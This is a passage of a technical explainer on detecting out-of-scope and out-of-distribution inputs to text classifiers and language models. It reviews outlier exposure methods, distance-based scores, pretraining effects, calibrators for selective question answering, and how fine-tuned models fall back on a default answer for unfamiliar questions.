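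Shared vocabulary, such as "bill" in requests about a bill's due date and its balance, doesn't seem to explain most of the confusion. When Zhang and colleagues masked the most common shared words, most of the confused pairs stayed confused. One request about improving a credit score became "i'd ___ to make my ___ ___ better", and the classifier labeled it as a request to change a credit limit with 86% confidence, though too little of the request remained to justify that confidence.

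The classifier had only learned what distinguishes the known intents from each other. If "bill balance" is the only known intent about bills, any sign of a bill is enough to identify it, and nothing in training encourages the network to learn the difference between an amount and a date. A training outlier about a due date would encourage this, but a sentence about a medieval bishop would not.

### Making outliers from supported requests

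Developers rarely have many such outliers, but they do have the supported requests. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made outliers by mixing them. BERT turns each request into a vector of 768 numbers. Their method picks two requests with different intents, with vectors h₁ and h₂, and computes

h = θ × h₁ + (1 − θ) × h₂

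where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result gets the label "reject". At θ = 0.5 it lies halfway between the two requests, and at θ = 0.95 it is almost identical to the first. No actual sentence needs to correspond to the mixed vector, so the method can produce as many as it likes at almost no cost.

Zhan and colleagues also added about half a million ordinary sentences from a question-answering dataset and two review collections. Each training batch had roughly one such sentence and four mixed vectors for every supported request, so outliers made up most of the training data. To test the method, they hid a share of CLINC150's intents during training and counted a hidden intent as correct if the classifier rejected it. This is the overall accuracy on known and unknown requests together:

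| Outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 38.8% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary sentences | 37.6% | 48.6% | 69.6% |
| Mixed vectors | 82.0% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Both | 88.4% | 88.3% | 88.1% |

A classifier trained with no outliers can never output "reject", so its accuracy is roughly the share of test requests with known intents. A fairer comparison is with the best earlier method, which used a separate outlier detector and reached 76.5%, 82.5% and 86.3%. The advantage over that method was therefore large when most intents were unknown and small when most were known.

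The mixed vectors produced most of the improvement, but they all lie between known intents, so they give the classifier no examples from further out. This may be why the ordinary sentences still added several points. The source of these sentences made little difference to accuracy, which changed by about one point at most when Zhan and colleagues replaced them with banking requests or programming questions.

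Outliers can also be too close to known intents. When Zhan and colleagues raised the number of mixed vectors per batch from 400 to 5,000 in a test on banking requests, accuracy dropped clearly. They suspected that some vectors fell within a known intent, which would make "reject" the wrong label. *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (2022) found such cases and proposed softer labels in place of a full "reject". *DROID* (2025) still uses the basic recipe, combining mixed vectors with sentences from the same question-answering dataset, and worked most reliably with about 500 of each per training epoch.

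Pseudo Outlier Exposure, the method by Kim and colleagues, masks words in a request one at a time until the sentence falls outside the known intents. In "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", it might mask "savings", then "checking", then "move". The method measures this with a distance that accounts for how much the training examples vary in each direction. For a classifier trained on CLINC150, the masked requests fell roughly halfway between real test requests and movie reviews.

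Kim and colleagues then retrained the network with an added loss that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Only this loss treats the masked requests as an extra class, and the classifier keeps its original outputs. Detection relies on a request's distance from the known intents.

With 50 training examples per intent, training with masked requests as outliers raised AUROC on CLINC150 to 97.5%, from 96.8% for an ordinary classifier using the same distance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of supported requests, the share of out-of-scope queries accepted fell from 17.6% to 12.1%. With 100 examples per intent, that share fell only from 12.7% to 12.3%, and a similar loss without outliers reduced it further, to 11.2%. The masked requests therefore helped mainly when real training data was scarce.

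When they masked more words than the rule required, which moved the outliers further from the known intents, detection got worse on every dataset they tried. When they used the masked requests with a uniform target instead of an extra class, AUROC was 96.9%, compared with 97.5% for the extra class. This comparison changes more than the target, because the added loss also groups the known intents more tightly.

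*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a neat way to make outliers by changing the list of intents instead of the request. A small classifier handles the easy requests and passes the ones it is uncertain about to a language model, along with descriptions of three candidate intents. To train the language model, the developers show it each request twice, once with the classifier's top candidates and the correct label, and once with three wrong intents and the label "out-of-scope". Because the request is identical in both copies, the model can't infer the label from its wording alone and has to compare the request with the descriptions.

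### Starting from a few real examples

A deployed assistant soon receives some real out-of-scope requests. GOLD, a method by Chen and Yu (2021), in *GOLD*, multiplies a small set of them. The set is 1% of the size of the supported training data, or about 220 examples for one of their datasets. The method has four steps:

1. For each known out-of-scope example, search an auxiliary corpus for similar sentences. "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?" might bring up "Will it rain that day?"
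2. Put the new sentence in place of a randomly chosen user turn in the original conversation.
3. Have three existing outlier detectors vote on the result, and keep it if at least two flag it.
4. Train a new detector on the supported requests, the original examples and the accepted ones, up to about 24 for each original.

Chen and Yu tested GOLD on three dialogue datasets. On STAR, which has conversations from many domains, AUROC rose from 80.0% for the best existing method to 86.8%. On FLOW, which is about calendars and similar tasks, it rose from 72.2% to 80.2%. On ROSTD, which has single commands, it rose from 99.0% to 99.9%. At 95% detection, the false alarm rate was almost zero on ROSTD, but 56% on STAR and 61% on FLOW. A detector trained on all of STAR's 1,248 real out-of-scope training examples had an AUROC of 98.7% and a false alarm rate of 11%, so the generated examples were much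 less useful than more real ones.

Searching for similar sentences helped less than one might expect, since replacing them with randomly chosen sentences still gave an AUROC of 85.3% on STAR. Much of the gain over existing methods therefore probably came from the real examples, which those methods did not train on. Halving the number of real examples and doubling the number generated per example also made results much worse.

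Chen and Yu found that the best replacement sentences were moderately similar to the real examples. Near-paraphrases did worse than looser matches, probably because they added little variety. Medical questions, which are unlike anything in the three datasets, did worse than general questions from Quora. Skipping the vote also reduced performance, especially on STAR, where some Quora questions overlapped with supported requests.

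### Outliers written by language models

A language model can write outliers, including ones close to the supported intents. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) used ChatGPT to build five datasets of out-of-scope requests that share features with supported ones. Three classifiers were worse at detecting these than ordinary out-of-scope requests. Adding such requests to the training data improved detection of both kinds.

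The most informative test of written outliers comes from a neighboring task, content moderation. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, trained the same kind of classifier either on outliers written by Llama 3 70B or on real outliers, and then tested both versions on real ones. This shows how much is lost by using written examples. The classifiers had a reject class alongside two ordinary labels. One judged whether online comments were toxic, and the other whether a chatbot's answers involved unethical behavior such as lying. The figures are the share of outliers that each method accepted at a threshold that also accepted 95% of normal inputs:

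| Task | Test outliers | Confidence only | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Math problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Programming problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | Movie reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | Statements about minority groups | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical answers | Math problems | 91.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
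| Unethical answers | Programming problems | 98.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Unethical answers | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical answers | Discrimination and offensive language | 93.4% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Written outliers worked as well as real ones when the test outliers were far from the task. For closer outliers, they were still much better than confidence alone but clearly worse than real data. Training on outliers could also make the classifier less accurate on its normal task. On the sexual content, drugs and weapons test, that accuracy fell from 83.5% without outliers to 68.9% with written ones and 73.5% with real ones. Training a separate detector on top of an unchanged classifier avoids this loss, and in the toxic comment tests it detected outliers about as well.

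Abbas and colleagues told the language model what kind of outlier to write for each test, asking for math problems before the test on math problems and movie reviews before the test on movie reviews. Their results show that text from a language model can substitute for missing data when the developer knows what kind of request to expect. They are much weaker evidence about requests that nobody anticipated.

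### Meeting a different kind of request

Abbas and colleagues ran one test on a kind of input that was not in the training data. They trained the toxic comment classifier on math problems and statements about minority groups, then gave it programming problems. It accepted none of them at the usual threshold. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because programming problems look very different from online comments.

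Training on close outliers seems to help a classifier detect distant ones more than the reverse. Li and colleagues found that close outliers also improved detection of distant, ordinary ones. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained only on distant outliers (ordinary sentences) was poor at detecting hidden CLINC150 intents, and training on mixed vectors worked far better.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, designed off-topic request detectors to work for any chatbot with a defined purpose. The detectors read both the developer's instructions to the chatbot and the user's request. GPT-4o wrote the training data, which paired instructions, such as those for a healthcare policy assistant, with relevant and irrelevant requests. To test the detectors on requests they had not been trained on as a category, the researchers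 paired harmful requests from three other collections with randomly chosen instructions, since harmful requests are off-topic for almost any specialized chatbot.

One detector processed the instructions and the request together, and the other encoded them separately before comparing them. The first caught 99% of off-topic requests in held-out GPT-4o data, but only 74–83% of requests in unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. The second caught 95% and 86–99%, respectively. Chua and colleagues warn that language models can leave traces of their style in the data they write, and the first detector may have relied more heavily on such traces. The harmful collections contain almost no legitimate requests, so the results on them don't measure how often either detector would reject legitimate requests.

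## What pretraining changes

The outlier exposure experiments of 2018 used small GRUs without pretraining. Developers now usually fine-tune a pretrained network, which has already processed text on many subjects and in many styles outside the task. Pretraining might help the network distinguish text that doesn't belong to the task, or it might make the network confident about nearly everything.

Hendrycks and colleagues studied the effects of pretraining in 2020 in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks that build their representation of each word from the other words in the text. The study measured two abilities separately. A movie-review classifier should still correctly label reviews from a different website, because its labels still fit, but it should be unsure about a newsgroup post on motorcycles.

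### Accuracy on text from a new source

To measure accuracy, they trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another kind with the same labels. They used seven datasets, two of them as a pair:

| Data | Task | What changed between training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Positive or negative review | Short expert reviews, long amateur reviews |
| Yelp | Positive or negative review | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants |
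| Amazon | Star rating | Kinds of clothing, music, movies |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | Headlines, other news, image captions, video captions |
| ReCoRD | Questions about a news article | CNN, *Daily Mail* |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Telephone calls, conversations, letters |

The thirteen models came from three families. A bag-of-words model counts words and ignores their order. Word-vector models represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) from word2vec or GloVe, two collections that researchers had computed from large bodies of text. They average the vectors or feed them to a small network, such as an LSTM (a close relative of the GRU) or a convolutional network, which processes short runs of words. The third family was pretrained transformers, including RoBERTa, two sizes of BERT, and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

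The largest differences came from sentence similarity, where the score is the correlation with human ratings. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. On movie reviews, an LSTM trained on IMDb had 89.9% accuracy on IMDb and 63.7% on SST-2, while RoBERTa had 94.3% and 91.0%.

Transformers didn't always hold up so well. When the similarity task moved from headlines to other news sentences, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5 and the larger BERT from 88.3 to 63.6. BERT also did poorly at predicting star ratings for music after training on baby clothing. Pretraining mattered less when the changes were milder. Changing the cuisine in the restaurant reviews made little difference to most models, old or new.

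### Confidence on unrelated text

For detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and gave them text from five outside collections: newsgroup posts, image captions, news from a translation test, and sentence pairs from two inference tests (RTE and SNLI). The outlier score was maximum softmax probability, and training included no outliers. These are averages over the five collections:

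| Classifier | False alarms at 95% detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 85.4% | 60.4% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT Base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT Large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The paper describes the older models as frequently worse than chance. Their AUROC was below 50% in six of the 35 combinations of older model and outside collection. Four of the six involved newsgroup posts, on which the bag-of-words model scored 17%. The transformers always beat chance, and their AUROC was close to the 89.3% that the 2018 GRU reached on SST with outlier exposure, though the two sets of test outliers only partly overlap. At this level of performance, a system still flags three in ten ordinary reviews, which is too many for it to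 be of much use.

### Size, distillation and diversity

Larger transformers were not consistently more robust. When the text changed from headlines to other news, BERT Large lost 24.7 points and BERT Base lost 17.1. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, reduced robustness somewhat. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when the reading task moved from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base, and it had more false alarms in the detection test.

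Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that more diverse pretraining data helps, because RoBERTa, which learned from more varied text than BERT, usually lost less accuracy. Their results don't support the same conclusion for outlier detection. RoBERTa's average false alarm rate was 12.5 points higher than BERT Large's, mainly because of image captions (61% against 23%) and translation-test news (65% against 44%).

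It is less clear why pretraining helps. Better accuracy on the original task can't fully explain it. BERT Base and a convolutional network using word2vec were almost equally accurate on IMDb (91.8% and 91.0%), but on SST-2 BERT Base lost 4.3 points and the convolutional network lost 8.0. The amount of text can't fully explain it either, since GloVe's vectors came from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, mostly by analogy with image models, that the variety of the data and the training objective each explain part of the effect. The objective seems a plausible cause because GloVe stores one fixed vector per word, whereas BERT learns to fill in missing words from their context and so has to represent how words combine.

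Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, report a contrary result for a different kind of robustness, to mislabeled training data. They flipped some of the labels in the SST-2 and IMDb training data and measured accuracy on correctly labeled reviews. In their summary, flipping 30% of labels reduced accuracy from 94.25% to 80.39% for transformers, but only from 86.25% to 82.93% for LSTMs. But the 80.39% is the figure for BERT Base alone. BERT Large and RoBERTa still reached 88.0% and 88.7%, higher than every older model, although all three transformers lost more accuracy than either LSTM.

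Wrong labels in training are a separate problem from unfamiliar input in use, so this doesn't undermine the 2020 findings. It still matters for outlier exposure because generated outliers can also have wrong training targets.

### Measuring distance instead of confidence

The vector that a transformer computes for a text can hold information that the class probabilities discard. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used this vector to detect out-of-scope requests. Their outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the request to the nearest intent:

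d(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the vector for request x, μ_c is the average vector of the training requests for intent c, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much the training vectors vary around those averages in each direction.

Unlike ordinary distance, this measure divides by the variation. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and training requests vary a lot in the first (a variance of 4) and little in the second (0.25), with no correlation between them. A request 2 units from the average in the first number scores 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away in the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The second score is higher because supported requests almost never differ that much from the average in the second number.

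For RoBERTa fine-tuned on the supported intents, with no outliers in training, distance beat confidence on all three datasets:

| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, distance | False alarms at 95% detection, confidence | False alarms, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SNIPS, with some intents withheld | 95.3% | 97.6% | 25.5% | 12.3% |

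Podolskiy and colleagues attributed the improvement to the geometry of the vectors. Fine-tuning gathers the requests for each intent into a tight cluster, and the cluster centers lie at nearly right angles to each other. CLINC150's 150 centers span at most 150 directions, far fewer than the vector has. Out-of-scope requests deviate in the remaining directions, and because supported requests hardly vary there, even a small deviation produces a large distance. Neither RoBERTa before fine-tuning nor a convolutional network showed this pattern.

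Distillation worsened confidence-based detection but barely changed distance-based detection. The smaller network apparently still represented the difference between supported and unsupported requests, even when its class probabilities didn't reflect it.

The detector still struggled with out-of-scope requests that resembled a supported intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some of the other apparent errors were labeling mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that annotators had marked as out-of-scope.

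The best layer for measuring distance may be in the middle of the network. *VI-OOD* (Zhan, Liu and Wu, 2024) repeated the SST-2 test with a somewhat different set of outliers. At RoBERTa's final layer, AUROC was 89.9% with confidence and 98.0% with Mahalanobis distance. The researchers also compared all 24 layers using newsgroup posts as outliers, and roughly the ninth to the thirteenth worked best for every score they tried. Their explanation is that training on labels encourages the last layers to keep what distinguishes the classes and drop the rest, including much of what distinguishes outliers.

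A larger model did not remove this problem. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2 7B as a movie-review classifier. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 46.1%, slightly worse than guessing, while cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, gave 89.2%. When they also trained the model to reconstruct a blend of its layers' representations, Mahalanobis distance rose to 95.4%. So its performance depends heavily on how training has arranged the vectors. *Rainproof* (2022) describes a similar limit for models that generate text. A single Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal inputs form one cluster, but in these models they can form several, with no class labels to separate them.

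### A new topic or a new style

Whether confidence is a good signal depends on how the outlier differs from the training data. Arora and colleagues show why with a short derivation. It builds on their distinction between semantic and background shift by splitting a text into content and background. If the two are independent, then

p(class | text) ∝ p(content | class) × p × p(class)

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore doesn't change with style, but the probability a language model assigns to the text depends on both content and background.

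They compared the two scores on 14 pairs of datasets, using a fine-tuned RoBERTa for confidence and a fine-tuned GPT-2 for surprise. These are some of the AUROC figures:

| Normal data | Outliers | Main change | Confidence | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Content | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four classes of encyclopedia entry | Ten other classes | Content | 88.8% | 75.4% |
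| SST-2 reviews | IMDb reviews | Background | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| SST-2 reviews | Yelp reviews | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| RTE sentence pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | Background | 45.1% | 81.2% |

Confidence won on both changes of content, and surprise won on 11 of the 12 changes of background.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers label text from new sources and how well they detect it. The last row shows how these two abilities can conflict. The classifier trained on RTE was right on 75.1% of RTE pairs and 82.0% of SNLI pairs, so higher confidence on the "outliers" was justified. As pretraining makes classifiers more accurate on text from new sources, confidence should become less useful for flagging that text. Arora and colleagues suggest that when only the background changes, adapting the classifier might work better than having it abstain.

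Each score does poorly on some test sets. One set pairs sentences that share most of their words although neither follows from the other. A classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other stays confident on these pairs, and the confidence score's AUROC was only 55.0%. Surprise reached 98.3%, probably because the sentences came from a few rigid templates. On another set, made of ordinary pairs with a phrase like "and false is not true" added, surprise fell to 44.5% and confidence was only 60.5%.

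### Detection without fine-tuning

If training on labels discards information about outliers, a network without that training might detect them better. Uppaal and colleagues tested this by using pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They needed examples from the task only to compute the means and covariance for Mahalanobis distance.

In one test, newsgroup posts were the normal data, and the threshold was set to accept 95% of them. Before fine-tuning, the network accepted 0% of the outliers from six of seven outside collections, including CLINC150 requests and short movie reviews, and 1.2% from the seventh, IMDb reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, the same network accepted 9–29% of the outliers, depending on the collection. With IMDb as the normal data and SST-2 as the outliers, it accepted 0.4% of the outliers before fine-tuning and 61.8% after.

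The results reversed when the outliers were withheld topics from the same news outlet as the training articles. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 55.0%, barely above guessing, to 87.7%. With a different outlier score, the distance to nearby training examples, AUROC rose from 81.6% to 92.5%. Pretrained RoBERTa puts the outlet's articles in one cluster regardless of topic, which makes articles from elsewhere easy to detect and new topics hard to detect. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by topic, which helps with new topics, but text from elsewhere can then land between the new clusters.

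This largely reconciles the finding with that of Podolskiy and colleagues, who needed fine-tuning to get good results. Their out-of-scope requests resembled the supported ones in style, so their task was closer to detecting withheld news topics than to detecting movie reviews among newsgroup posts.

Developers usually need a working classifier as well, so they can't skip fine-tuning. When Uppaal and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer, accuracy was 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early was a partial compromise. In one setting, AUROC was 95.5% after one epoch and 91.9% after ten. A developer with enough memory could also keep two copies of the network, one for spotting foreign text and one for classification.

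### Large language models as detectors

A large language model can turn texts into vectors, which a standard outlier detector can then take as input. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared vectors from GloVe, BERT, LLaMA, Mistral and OpenAI embedding models. The detectors learned only from normal texts. Vectors from large language models gave the best results on every dataset. On Reuters news, the average AUROC over ten detectors was 76.3% with GloVe, at most 80.3% with BERT and 92.5% with the best large language model.

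Better vectors hardly helped on one dataset, in which positive IMDb reviews were the normal data and negative reviews were the outliers. Every set of vectors averaged between 44% and 57%. Nothing in a collection of positive reviews indicates that sentiment is the property that matters. A positive review of a thriller may well be closer to a negative review of the same film than to a positive review of a different film.

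Prompting a language model avoids this problem, because the developer can state what matters. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *AD-LLM*, gave GPT-4o the names of the normal categories and asked it to score each text, with no training on the task. In a second version, they also named the category of the outliers. These are its AUROC figures, alongside the best conventional detector trained on normal texts:

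| Dataset | Normal categories named | Outlier category also named | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.3% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| BBC News | 95.7% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| IMDb reviews | 93.5% | 96.7% | 73.7% |
| N24 News | 76.7% | 99.0% | 83.2% |
| Spam text messages | 79.4% | 98.6% | 94.0% |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o consistently outperforms trained detectors holds only when the prompt names the outlier category. Given only the normal categories, GPT-4o outperformed them on two of the five datasets. Longer category descriptions, written by GPT-4o itself, raised the N24 figure to 87.9%, compared with 99.0% when the prompt named the outlier category. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may need less help.

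In dialogue systems, the list of supported intents can serve as the description. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku, given only the list, with a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on labeled requests. On CLINC150, Haiku and RoBERTa were statistically tied at 88.5% and 89.1%, and Haiku was better at catching out-of-scope queries, catching 85.6% of them. On a different app's intents, Haiku scored about 94% and the same RoBERTa classifier scored 0%, because none of its outputs were on the new list. On ATIS, a dataset of air travel requests, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Haiku 84.1%. RoBERTa was also about a thousand times cheaper and faster.

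### What outlier exposure still adds

Outlier exposure now adds little when text comes from a clearly different source. A distance score on an unmodified encoder (a network like RoBERTa that turns text into vectors) already separates such text almost perfectly, without auxiliary outliers. Abbas and colleagues found large gains on math and programming problems, but the comparison was with softmax confidence, a weak baseline for pretrained models. A distance score might have caught those problems too.

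Outliers that resemble the task data can still add a lot to a pretrained network. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with withheld classes, BERT gained little from Wikipedia text but a great deal from real examples of those classes. This advantage can shrink when the labeled data is plentiful and the score is good, as it did for Kim and colleagues' masked requests on CLINC150.

Arora and colleagues point out that every detector assumes something about how outliers will differ from normal text, and that training on similar outliers is a direct way to supply that assumption. Naming the outlier category in a prompt does much the same thing in a few words. Both methods require the developer to anticipate the kind of outlier, and Zhan and colleagues consider it difficult to find a dataset that represents everything a deployed system might receive. Tests that grade outliers by their distance from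 the known classes make it easier to see where the extra training helps. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a toolkit for building text classifiers, uses four grades, from withheld classes in the same category as the known ones to gibberish.

### What counts as unfamiliar

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that training on web-scale text has made the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution "blurry". That is true if "out-of-distribution" means unlike anything the network has ever processed. RoBERTa was pretrained on such varied text that few ordinary English sentences would count as out-of-distribution in this sense.

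For a classifier, though, the boundary depends on the task data. A network can have processed millions of recipes and still place them far from a set of newsgroup posts. Familiarity with both kinds of text probably helps it tell them apart. A method that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes makes direct use of this. It scores a text by how much more probable the text is under a language model fine-tuned on the task data than under the original pretrained model:

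score = log p_fine-tuned(text) − log p_pretrained(text)

A high score means the text resembles the task data in particular. Repetitive sentences are easy for both models to predict, so comparing the models should cancel much of the advantage that repetition gives under a single model.

All of these scores compare an input with a sample of normal inputs or a description of the task. A general-purpose assistant has no reference that narrow, because almost any question is within its task. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks much like one about a famous person's, and the distance between the two questions is weak evidence of whether the model learned either date.

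## From uniform predictions to "I don't know": how the analogy works

When a question's distance from the task data is a weak guide to whether the system will answer it correctly, a developer can use a record of which questions the system got right. Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a small model on such a record in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). Their method falls between outlier exposure and "I don't know" tuning. It uses examples from outside the task, as outlier exposure does, but its training target is whether an answer was correct, regardless of where the question came from.

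### Learning from mistakes in another domain

The question-answering system was BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a stretch of the passage. Five other datasets served as outside domains. They have the same format but different passages (news stories or web snippets, for example) and different kinds of question. Each experiment used one of the five as a known outside domain and another as an unknown one:

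1. Fine-tune BERT on SQuAD alone.
2. Run it on held-back SQuAD questions and on 2,000 questions from the known outside domain, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Train a second model, called the calibrator, to predict those marks.
4. Test on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unknown domain, showing BERT's answer only if the calibrator rates it above a threshold.

The calibrator was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It received the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer and BERT's five highest probabilities, but not the question.

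Kamath and colleagues measured how many questions the system could answer while keeping a given accuracy on the ones it answered. These are averages over all 20 pairs of known and unknown domains:

| How the system decides when to answer | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with BERT also fine-tuned on the known domain | 51.8% | 22.8% |
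| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Outlier detector with the same data and inputs | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outside examples helped with a domain the calibrator had never seen, but only by 2.4 points at 80% accuracy. Most of the gain over BERT's own probability came from having a calibrator at all.

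The outlier detector was the same random forest, trained on the same examples to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and it did worse than BERT's probability alone. BERT answered 40–48% of questions correctly in four of the five outside domains, so a system that abstains on every question from outside SQuAD loses many correct answers. Kamath and colleagues contrast their aim with outlier exposure on this point, because outlier exposure penalizes confidence even on outside examples that the model would have got right.

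BERT needed correcting because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in different domains. When its top probability was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so no single threshold suited both. On tests drawn entirely from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage.

Part of the correction seems to have come from recognizing which dataset a question came from. Without passage length as an input, the calibrator could answer only 51.7% of questions at 80% accuracy. Passage length differs a lot between the datasets, although longer passages also contain more wrong answers to choose from. The calibrator helped most when the known and unknown domains were similar, such as two trivia datasets that both used web snippets. No outside dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

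Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried a similar design on Qwen3-14B, a language model that had to answer without a passage to consult. They left the answering model unchanged and fine-tuned a separate copy to estimate the probability that a proposed answer was correct, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The system showed an answer only if this estimate exceeded a threshold, which was 65% in one test and 85% in another. Averaged over the two tests, the system answered 30.9% of the trivia questions, compared with 20.2% when it used the original model's own calibrated estimates. The share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

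The result on a second dataset, NQ-Open, was much weaker. The system answered 9.5% of questions and got 43% of those wrong, so under the scoring rule it would have done better by never answering. The trained copy still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one in 79% of pairings, compared with 65% for the original model, so its ordering of answers carried over better than its probabilities. A manual review found that strict automatic grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, but fixing the reviewed cases didn't lift the NQ-Open score above zero.

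### The blind guess

Unlike a calibrator, "I don't know" tuning changes the answering model itself, and the best account of what the model learns grew out of research on ordinary classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often move toward a constant as inputs become less like its training data. This constant is usually close to the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that output is the label frequencies in the training data, which are uniform if the classes are balanced.

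They traced the drift to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals there, so the output depends mostly on the fixed terms that each layer adds regardless of the input. Seven of their eight datasets contained images, and the other contained product reviews. The tendency did not hold for inputs designed to fool the network, and the drift was far from complete in the movie-review classifiers that stayed confident about newsgroup posts. One could view outlier exposure as pushing a classifier further in the direction it already drifts, though this is an inference that neither paper states.

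Kang and colleagues argue that pretraining changes what the constant reflects. A fine-tuned language model can draw on pretraining for familiar questions, so it needs a fallback only for the others. Their "blind guess" is the single distribution over responses that minimizes the loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples i

Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target response or a reward, and L is the loss. P is the same for every question, so the guess is blind. They hypothesize that the model learns this response during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

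With ordinary fine-tuning, a model that has to guess blindly minimizes its loss by giving each response a probability equal to its share of the targets. Suppose 100 unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the correct answers A, B, C and D 25 times each. Giving each letter 25% results in a loss of log 4, or 1.39, per question, the same minimum as for a uniform output over four topics in outlier exposure. If 50 of the targets are B and 50 are C, the loss for an even split between those two is 0.69. If all 100 targets are "I don't know", the loss for always writing it is zero.

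To do better than 1.39 in the first case, the model would have to memorize the answers one by one. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* found that models learn fine-tuning examples containing new facts significantly more slowly than examples that fit what they already know, and that they become more prone to making things up as they eventually learn the new facts. The blind guess therefore probably describes a briefly fine-tuned model better than one trained until it has memorized everything.

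### Moving the fallback

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the targets for unfamiliar examples and keeping the rest of training the same. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, and one set of runs used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They called a training question unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter less than about 70% probability, and balanced the data so that half the questions were unfamiliar.

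In one run, the targets were spread evenly over A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 25% for each letter. In the other run, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, that model's predictions moved to an even split between B and C, whichever letter was correct. Both models still favored the right answer on familiar questions.

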